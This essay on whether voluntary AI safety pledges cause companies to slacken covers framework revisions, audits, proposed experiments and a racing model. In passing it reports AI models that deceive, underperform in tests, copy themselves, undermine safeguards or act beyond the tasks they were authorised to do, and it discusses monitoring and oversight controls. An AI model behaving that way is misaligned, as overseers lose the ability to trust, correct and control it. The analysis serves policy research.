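OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had listed persuasion among the risks that could block a release. The new version removed persuasion from that list, and OpenAI said it would address it through other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

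OpenAI attached conditions to that clause. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards without the public knowing. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and a careless competitor could now give it a reason to do less.

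Other parts of the framework became more specific. OpenAI listed further capabilities to investigate, including whether a model could copy itself, deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates OpenAI highest of any company for the risks it covers. The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the 2023 version also gave them the final decision.

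### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

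Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and, on the policy's website, admitted to several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

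Few companies publish a list of their own failures, as Anthropic did, and rushed tests may well be worse. But Anthropic also responded to a three-day delay by giving itself three more months.

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a government. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

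The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as an attempt to strengthen what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent.

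In place of the old promise, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. In April, the company revised the policy to make clearer that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Another revision that month allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the company's board, to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In November, METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

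Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic says it expects to keep changing the policy. It explained this change publicly and at length, as the Seoul text requires of companies that revise their approach. But the promise in that text to hold back dangerous models has no exception for competition.

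Revisions like these make follow-through harder to measure because they change P, the effort promised. If a developer promises 100 hours of testing, rewrites its policy to promise 60, and then does 60, it has met its current policy but fallen 40 hours short of the original. Anyone scoring AI companies therefore has to state which version of a policy they are using.

Other companies besides Anthropic have withdrawn promises this way. In 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation, as Wildeford notes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

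### Where effort held steady or increased

Developers have sometimes applied costly safeguards before they were sure their policies required them. Anthropic introduced its stricter security and deployment standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

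Anthropic has also kept more routine promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by any future model clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required one. By April, it had met two of the goals in its new safety roadmap.

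Some companies have also made their information sharing more formal. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that nine of the 16 White House signers were sharing information with other companies by the end of 2024. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum said in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had taken part or what kinds of incident they had shared. OpenAI has also published regular reports since early 2024 on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models.

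Safety frameworks have also become more detailed in places. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks, but described both as limited in scope and independent oversight. New laws in California and the European Union, which refer to such frameworks, may explain some of this progress.

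Two decisions in 2026 came closest to what the companies had promised at Seoul. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks without human help. It did not release a comparable model to the public until June, with additional safeguards. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only six weeks before it restricted Mythos, but in this case the weaker promise did not lead the company to release a dangerous model at the first opportunity.

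Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

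Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is better evidence of effort than any published document. It is less clear that OpenAI's pledges influenced the decision much, because customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A developer that had never signed anything might also have shelved it.

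## Is the AI record moral licensing or something else?

In every well-documented case of an AI developer weakening or breaking a promise, competition and changed views about risk and cost explain the change at least as well as moral licensing does, and insiders mostly point to those causes. Licensing could still have contributed, because people rarely say that a good deed has made them less careful, and there are too few AI companies to detect a modest effect statistically.

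### What would each explanation predict?

At least six other explanations could produce a similar record. Two have already come up: selection, where signers differed from other companies before they signed, and decoupling, where they adopted a policy for show. A company might also cut its testing because a rival is about to release a better model, whether or not it had signed a pledge. Vague wording allows a company to do little and sincerely believe it has complied. A company may also change its mind about how dangerous its models are, or about what a safeguard costs.

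Finally, a company may sign to persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspected a similar motive among the Business Roundtable signers, which lobbied more than their peers, but could not test it directly.

| Explanation | Effort before signing | Effort after signing | Safety work the pledge does not cover | What insiders would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | No particular pattern | Falls below what it would have been, starting around the signing date | May fall too, since nobody is checking it | "We've signed, so we've done our part" |
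| Selection | Already different from non-signers | The difference stays about the same | Differs in the same way | "We were doing this anyway" |
| Decoupling | No particular pattern | No change, apart from more documents | No change | "Nobody consults the policy when we decide" |
| Competitive pressure | Depends on how close rivals are | Falls when rivals catch up, at signers and non-signers alike | Falls too | "We can't slow down alone" |
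| Vague wording | No particular pattern | Rises where the promise is exact, but not where it is loose | No change | "We think this complies" |
| Changed beliefs | Matches the earlier beliefs | Falls for risks that now seem smaller or safeguards that now seem too costly | Changes in the same way | "That work isn't worth what it costs" |
| Forestalling regulation | Rises as a law becomes likely | Holds up until the threat of a law passes | Low, unless lawmakers are watching | "This shows we don't need a law" |

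The timing of a decline in safety work is probably the most useful clue, since only licensing ties it to the signature. A decline in work outside the pledge is less useful than it seems, because reassigning staff can also cause it. If a company has ten safety staff and assigns four of them to tests it has just promised, its other safety work loses four people even without licensing. Licensing would reduce the total amount of safety work, whereas reassignment would leave it unchanged.

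The explanations can also combine. A company might shorten a test because of competition and find the shorter test easier to accept because of its past pledges.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 computing power to its team working on how to control very capable AI, but people familiar with the matter say the team got far less. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

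Vague wording could explain part of the shortfall, even though the promise included a number. The promise covered four years, and a fifth spread evenly over that time is only 5% a year. But the vagueness doesn't explain why OpenAI reportedly kept refusing the team's requests.

The sequence resembles Gollwitzer's experiments, in which students did less work after someone noticed their intentions. To show licensing, though, we would need to know what the team would have received without the promise. OpenAI announced the team and the promise together, so we don't even have an earlier figure for comparison.

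People who knew the company have described other causes. Jan Leike blamed a preference for products, and Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, pointed to a change in who held power. He told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about the culture even before November 2023, when three board members focused on safety lost their seats, and that their removal settled the matter.

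In a 2025 statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected a series of gradual steps. On the new view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. A company that believed this would have less reason to fund a team preparing for a single decisive moment.

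However, the statement appeared about ten months after the team broke up, so it may be a justification after the fact. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the new text favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

Competition, changed beliefs and a change of leadership all remain plausible explanations here. Licensing is also possible, but nobody has reported that executives felt they had done enough by making the announcement.

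### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause fits moral licensing poorly. A company using a pledge as a licence would want to keep the pledge, because the pledge earns the credit, and quietly do less. Anthropic instead weakened its promise in public and took criticism for it. Decoupling also fits poorly, because a company that ignores its own policy has little need to rewrite it.

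Anthropic says that the original policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, such as better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. If so, the pledge raised its effort, at least for a time. The company gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
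- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

This is a company's account of its own conduct, so it deserves some scepticism. But the company's reasons are specific, and they match the predictions for competition, unclear terms and a changed view of costs. GovAI thinks the main justification is a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses loses out while its rivals carry on.

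GovAI also points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. If finding a dangerous ability would force a company to stop work, the company has a reason not to look very hard for one. It could then end up testing less than it would have without the pledge, even if nobody felt or appeared more moral for signing it. There is no evidence that Anthropic tested less for this reason, and it applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 while still unsure whether they were necessary.

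Reputation could have played a smaller part. Anthropic was known for caution, which may have made its retreat easier to defend than the same decision by another developer. That would be a case of moral credentials, but no study has measured this effect.

### Has anyone treated a pledge as enough?

There is hardly any direct evidence of licensing, which would be a memo, interview or witness account showing that somebody gave a pledge as the reason for doing no more. The nearest example concerns officials rather than companies.

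On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the accord as "mission accomplished". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

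"Mission accomplished" is Basu's phrase. Sacks credited the companies, but he did not write that the government should therefore do less. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Officials who considered the matter closed would have had little reason to include those terms.

Congress did not pass a safety law that autumn, but the Senate talks were in trouble before the accord. Nearly three weeks before the signing, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute among senators over how far a bill should go. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The accord cannot have caused a delay that preceded it, unless senators already expected the accord and were waiting for it.

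Later events fit licensing better, but only in their timing. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with the executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Both events could reflect satisfaction with the accord, but given the earlier dispute, they seem more likely to reflect a dislike of regulation that the same people already had.

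Insiders at AI companies describe competitive pressure rather than satisfaction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after also working at OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and said the most senior employees were the most worried. Nolan (2026) reports both accounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

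David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left that autumn. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and says that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Robinson documented OpenAI's safety work, so he was well placed to notice if colleagues treated the documents as a substitute for it. But his complaint is about speed, which fits competition better than moral licensing.

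One part of Coxon's account does resemble moral credentials. He says Anthropic's staff justify the race by arguing that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Their belief in their own good character then makes building a dangerous technology look like a precaution. But that belief rests on a comparison with rivals, and it might be correct. Nobody has shown that signing pledges strengthened it.

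The lack of testimony is some evidence against the version of licensing in which managers turn down requests by pointing to a pledge. The safety staff who made those requests would have heard them say it, and although several safety staff have left and complained in public, none of those mentioned here describes this. Executives who unconsciously feel better about themselves after signing would not report it, and their staff might not notice, so the lack of testimony is almost no evidence against that version.

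### Why can't company data settle the question?

There are too few companies for a study to reliably detect moral licensing. With 16 signers and 16 comparable non-signers, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were about 1.0 standard deviation. If licensing were as strong in companies as the first meta-analysis found it to be in individuals (0.31 standard deviations), the study would detect it about 14% of the time.

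Wang and colleagues report that the 16 signers' White House scores have a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. An effect of 1.0 would therefore be about six of the study's 30 indicators, a very large change in conduct for a signature to cause. An effect of 0.31 would be about two indicators, and the two people scoring the companies initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all scores.

A measure of each company's effort before it signed would make smaller effects detectable by accounting for lasting differences between companies. If earlier and later scores had a correlation of r, the smallest detectable effect would be multiplied by √(1 − r²). It would fall from 1.0 to about 0.6 with a correlation of 0.8, and only to about 0.43 with a correlation of 0.9.

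Most leading developers signed, so there are not 16 comparable non-signers. Comparing early signers with late ones does not solve the problem. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. That gap is about four times as large as a licensing effect of 0.31 would be, and a two-month difference in signing dates is very unlikely to have caused it.

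Frontier Model Forum membership divides the companies in almost the same way as signing date. All six members signed in July, and they averaged 74%. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 37%, which is below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but this suggests that the scores reflect the kind of company more than the date it signed.

Outsiders also disagree about what counts as effort. Mistral, which signed at Seoul and got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, objects that the index penalises open models. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral says that business customers can build in the safety controls they need and that independent scrutiny of open models is a safeguard. A researcher who accepted this would score Mistral quite differently.

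Staff numbers are no easier to interpret. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to a correction to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that research leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Preparedness team's headcount might have fallen to zero while the same people did the same work elsewhere.

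### What kinds of study could help?

Researchers could compare companies that had signed with those that had not yet done so. The first 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments nine months before the four that joined in February 2025. But with groups this small, researchers could detect only an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. One of the four, Magic, had also published a safety framework months before it signed.

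A government planning a new pledge could create a much better comparison by inviting companies in random order. It would have to include smaller developers and businesses that build products on other companies' models. If it invited 100 companies first and another 100 a year later, researchers could detect an average effect of about 0.4. To avoid selection bias, they would have to compare all the invited companies, including those that didn't sign, with all those still waiting. If only half of the invited companies signed, the effect on those that did would have to be about 0.8 to be detectable.

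Researchers could also track safety work inside each company every month for a year or two before and after signing. They would record staff hours, spending and computing time, both for work the pledge names and for other safety work. They would need to define the tasks beforehand so that a reorganisation did not look like a cut. If licensing occurs, total safety work should drop below its earlier trend around the time of signing, by more than at companies that have not signed.

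Other events around the same date could easily hide such a change. OpenAI announced its pledge of computing power 16 days before it signed the White House commitments. Nolan reports that in the weeks before the September 2026 accord, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation. The amount of safety work was probably unusually high then, so a later decline might only be a return to normal.

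### An experiment with AI employees

An experiment on employees gets around the small number of companies. The one proposed here would test whether reminding employees of their company's pledge changes how much money they donate to AI safety.

The participants would be technical staff and managers at companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments. In a first survey, each would divide an imaginary budget between safety work and product development. This would measure how much they favour safety before any reminder.

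Two weeks later, they would take a second survey and read one of two passages of equal length, chosen at random. One would describe their company's public commitment to outside testing, and the other its early products. Everyone would then read the same summary of the safety work already under way. Otherwise, people who read about the pledge might give less to safety because they assumed more work was being done, which would be a reasonable response and not licensing.

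Participants would then divide $50,000 among three uses:

- outside tests for dangerous capabilities, which the reminder mentions;
- rehearsals of how to respond when a model acts without authorisation, which it does not mention;
- software that makes models cheaper to run.

The researchers would choose one participant at random and spend $50,000 as that person had decided. The main outcome would be the combined percentage each participant gave to the first two uses. Afterwards, participants would rate how strongly they agreed that their company had already done its share for safety.

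Since licensing may depend on an audience, the computer would also randomly assign half of each group to be observed. Those participants would learn that a panel of outside safety researchers would see their decision, with their name, and discuss it with them. The others would answer anonymously. The analysis would estimate

safety share = β₀ + β₁ × reminder + β₂ × observed + β₃ × (reminder × observed) + β₄ × earlier safety share

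The variables *reminder* and *observed* each equal ½ for people in the named condition and −½ for everyone else, so β₁ is the average effect of the reminder. Licensing predicts a negative β₁, and consistency predicts a positive one. If licensing occurs only when people are observed, β₃ should be negative.

A sensible target is an effect of 0.15, the size that Many Labs 3 found in its large replication. Detecting it with 80% power would normally take 698 people in each group, one with the reminder and one without. If answers to the two surveys had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first survey's answers would cut this by 36%, to 447 in each group, or 894 altogether. To allow for one person in five dropping out between surveys, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,120.

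If the safety share had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people, this study could detect a fall from 40% to 37%. It could also detect a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations between the reminder's effects on observed and anonymous participants, well below the gap of 0.52 that Rotella and colleagues' corrected figures imply.

Recruitment would be difficult but probably possible. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. But the study should not rely on people like these signatories, because they may be more committed to safety than their colleagues.

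The answers would also help distinguish the explanations. If the reminder moved money from rehearsals to outside tests but left the total unchanged, it would only have redirected attention. If the total fell and people agreed more strongly that their company had done its share, that would be the first good evidence of licensing in AI companies. The margin of error would be about 0.10 standard deviations, so an estimate of zero would rule out all but a small effect of reminders.

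The experiment would not rule out an effect of signing itself. Many employees in the comparison group would already know about the pledge, so the experiment might underestimate how much the pledge had changed them. The employees would also be making one decision about somebody else's money, with no rival about to launch a better product.

Researchers could run a version of the experiment with government officials, who would divide staff time between preparing AI legislation and other work. Officials are harder to recruit, though. Hafner-Burton and colleagues surveyed 95 people for their study of trade agreements, and an experiment of that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

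## Which features of a pledge make later slackening less likely?

Researchers have tested several features that might help signers keep a pledge, but have barely tested whether any of them prevents moral licensing. An initial sacrifice has the most direct evidence as a safeguard against licensing, but that evidence comes from studies of individuals, not companies. Precise wording, deadlines, progress reports, audits and penalties mainly make it harder for a signer to do less than it promised.

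Even perfect enforcement would prevent licensing in the promised work only if the company promised at least as much as it would have done anyway (P ≥ E₀), and it would not protect safety work that the pledge leaves out.

Signers could promise not to cut their total safety work below the previous year's level. This would cover the work that a list of new tasks misses, though last year's effort is an imperfect substitute for E₀ because a growing company would probably have done more each year.

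### Precise wording and deadlines

After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges:

- **Precision.** Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Targeting.** Each commitment should apply to particular companies or to one layer of the supply chain, such as companies that train models. The 2023 text asked for tighter security around model weights even from companies that largely do not develop models.
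- **Public verification.** Signers could, for example, publish a report after six months on what they did under each commitment.

The recommendations to make pledges precise are based on the difficulty of scoring vague promises, not on a comparison of precise and vague pledges. Precision would make breaches easier to recognise. It should also prevent licensing through moral credentials, which depends on ambiguity. It would do less to prevent licensing through moral credits, since a company could keep the precise promise and reduce its effort elsewhere.

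Deadlines affect when companies publish documents. Most of the Seoul signers' safety frameworks appeared shortly before the deadline, and the number stopped rising soon afterwards. But a single deadline could encourage licensing if a company that has met it regards the matter as finished. Recurring obligations, such as a new test report for every major model, would give the company less reason to think so.

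The White House Accord of September 2026 originally had no deadlines. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The companies agreed on dates only at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

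| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

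None of these dates had arrived when Stan wrote on 6 December. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but will find it harder to judge the minimum standards, which are internal to each company. The last commitment is worded even more weakly, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

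By Wang and colleagues' standards, the Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work, but no better targeted. It has the same commitments for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for Anthropic. None of its five dated commitments includes publishing what the auditors find.

### A sacrifice at the outset

Gneezy and colleagues' experiments and the foot-in-the-door studies suggest that a larger initial sacrifice makes licensing less likely, but Hong and colleagues' model implies that it makes licensing through reputation more likely. Nobody has tested either prediction on companies that sign pledges.

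A government could require a sacrifice by making companies pay for an outside audit before signing, or deposit money that they would lose if they broke the pledge. Either condition would also discourage companies that did not intend to comply from signing, so signers would look better than non-signers even if the sacrifice had changed nobody's conduct.

The first obvious new expense under the Accord is the auditor, which comes about three months after signing. If Gneezy and colleagues are right, paying for an auditor could make a company more committed to safety, provided its managers see the payment as their own choice. Managers who see it as a fee for staying on good terms with the White House will learn little about their own values from paying it.

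### Public progress reports

Public comparison seems to influence companies. The Society Pages summarises research by Sharkey and Bromley, who combined ratings of thousands of public companies with government data on toxic emissions. Companies with more rated peers were more likely to cut their own emissions, and the cuts were larger when those peers had better ratings. The effect depended on how competitive and how closely regulated the industry was. This is a correlation, and industries with many rated companies may differ in other ways. But the research uses data on actual pollution and ratings produced by outsiders.

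Companies' self-reporting has a worse record. Members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, assessed their own progress but cut pollution more slowly than other companies.

Favourable reports might even encourage licensing, as exceeding a social target may have done in Perkins and colleagues' study. A report that ranks a developer ahead of its rivals could lead its managers to think they can relax. Reporting total safety spending and staff hours each year, along with the list of completed promises, would at least make any resulting drop in effort visible.

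### Why did outside audits fail in the chemical industry?

Responsible Care provides a test of whether audits can make a weak pledge effective. From 2005, its members had to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

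*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft with a larger sample, reports averages that imply a typical plant's emissions fell by about 28% among members and 26% among non-members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measured in pounds, emissions fell more at members' plants, which could have made the audits look like a success. But those plants polluted more to begin with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds.

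The draft also suggests why certification achieved so little. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting, reviewing and meeting its environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. Companies also had little to fear from failing, since the association had not expelled anyone for non-compliance in the programme's first decade. And by 2002, laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to obey those laws too, so certification could add less.

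Audits have had better results elsewhere. In two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. However, companies choose whether to seek that certificate, so those that do may already have planned to improve. Responsible Care required every member to be certified, so its disappointing result is harder to explain by which companies chose certification.

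Another weakness is that companies often choose and pay their own auditors. Under the Accord, each company hires its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

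### What have audits of AI companies shown?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early example of the outside evaluation that the Accord calls for. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, but it suggested minor wording changes.

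In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

METR had much more access for two documents published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by July. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to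 protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

These reviews assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are. To detect licensing, an audit would instead have to compare records of how much safety work a company did before and after it signed. The Accord's auditors will assess whether controls work, so they could give good marks to a company that had reduced its effort but still met its own minimum standards.

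### Could watching a signer make licensing worse?

Monitoring should deter a company from breaking its promises, yet Rotella and colleagues found licensing only in experiments where other people could see what participants did. Both could be true. In a typical licensing experiment, observers see someone do a good deed, but that person has not committed to any further amount, so giving less to charity afterward breaks no promise. An auditor, by contrast, compares a company's later work with the amount it pledged, so a shortfall damages the company's reputation.

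If this explanation is right, publicity is riskiest when a company receives praise before anyone can hold it to a standard. The Accord followed this order. Nine weeks before the companies had any deadlines to meet, the executives signed it alongside President Trump, who published their signatures and praised the industry's self-policing.

A government worried about licensing could publish the commitments at once but save the ceremony until auditors had confirmed the first results. Kristofferson's experiments offer some evidence for this, since people who gave token support in private did more afterwards. But fewer companies might sign if they had to wait for the praise.

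Partial monitoring could also shift neglect to the work that isn't monitored. In Hong and colleagues' model, conduct that only insiders see gets worse as more of a person's other conduct becomes public. A developer whose auditor always examines its tests for biological risks might neglect its tests for deception. Auditors could reduce this danger by waiting until the developer has finished all its tests, then randomly choosing which ones to examine.

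### When do sanctions make voluntary commitments work?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study pledges that carry penalties. Two companies race to finish a project that takes W rounds of work. A safe company pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. In each round, the companies divide a small benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. The winner gets a large prize, B, which the companies share if they finish together. An unsafe company also has a probability r of a disaster that destroys all its gains.

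The table gives each company's average payoff per round, calculated with Han and colleagues' main values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000) and a 60% risk of disaster.

| Company | Rival | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | 61.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] | 30.8 |

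A company gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does. With these values, unsafe conduct prevails when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, even though both companies would do better if both were safe. Above that range, safe conduct spreads without enforcement. Below it, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones.

Han and colleagues then let companies commit to safe conduct before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a company that refuses cannot be punished for being unsafe. There are five strategies:

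- refuse to commit, and be unsafe;
- refuse to commit, but be safe anyway;
- commit, then cheat by being unsafe;
- commit and be safe if the rival commits too, but never punish a cheat;
- commit and be safe if the rival commits too, and punish a cheat.

Companies following either of the last two strategies act unsafely when their rival refuses to commit. Punishment slows the cheat down, but it also slows the punisher somewhat. In another version, an institution such as the European Union punishes the cheat instead. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread among 100 companies that tend to copy the more successful ones.

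When the risk was low, companies that refused to commit and took risks came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, the dominant companies were those that committed and punished others for breaking their commitments. At higher risks, most companies acted safely without committing. Punishing every unsafe company, whether or not it had committed, led to worse results. When the risk was low, it suppressed risk-taking that would have been beneficial, and in the middle range it left too much unsafe conduct if punishing was expensive.

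Commitments worked partly because companies that refused to commit gained no advantage over those that were safe only with partners who had also committed. Commitments also needed effective punishment. When punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher stayed ahead, but some cheats survived when the punisher lost all its speed.

The model assumes that someone always notices cheating. If audits miss some of it, the penalty has to be larger to deter it. In the example above, a company gains about 10 points a round by cheating while its rival stays safe. If an auditor catches only one cheat in five, removing that gain takes a penalty of more than 50 points, which is nearly everything the company would earn by being safe.

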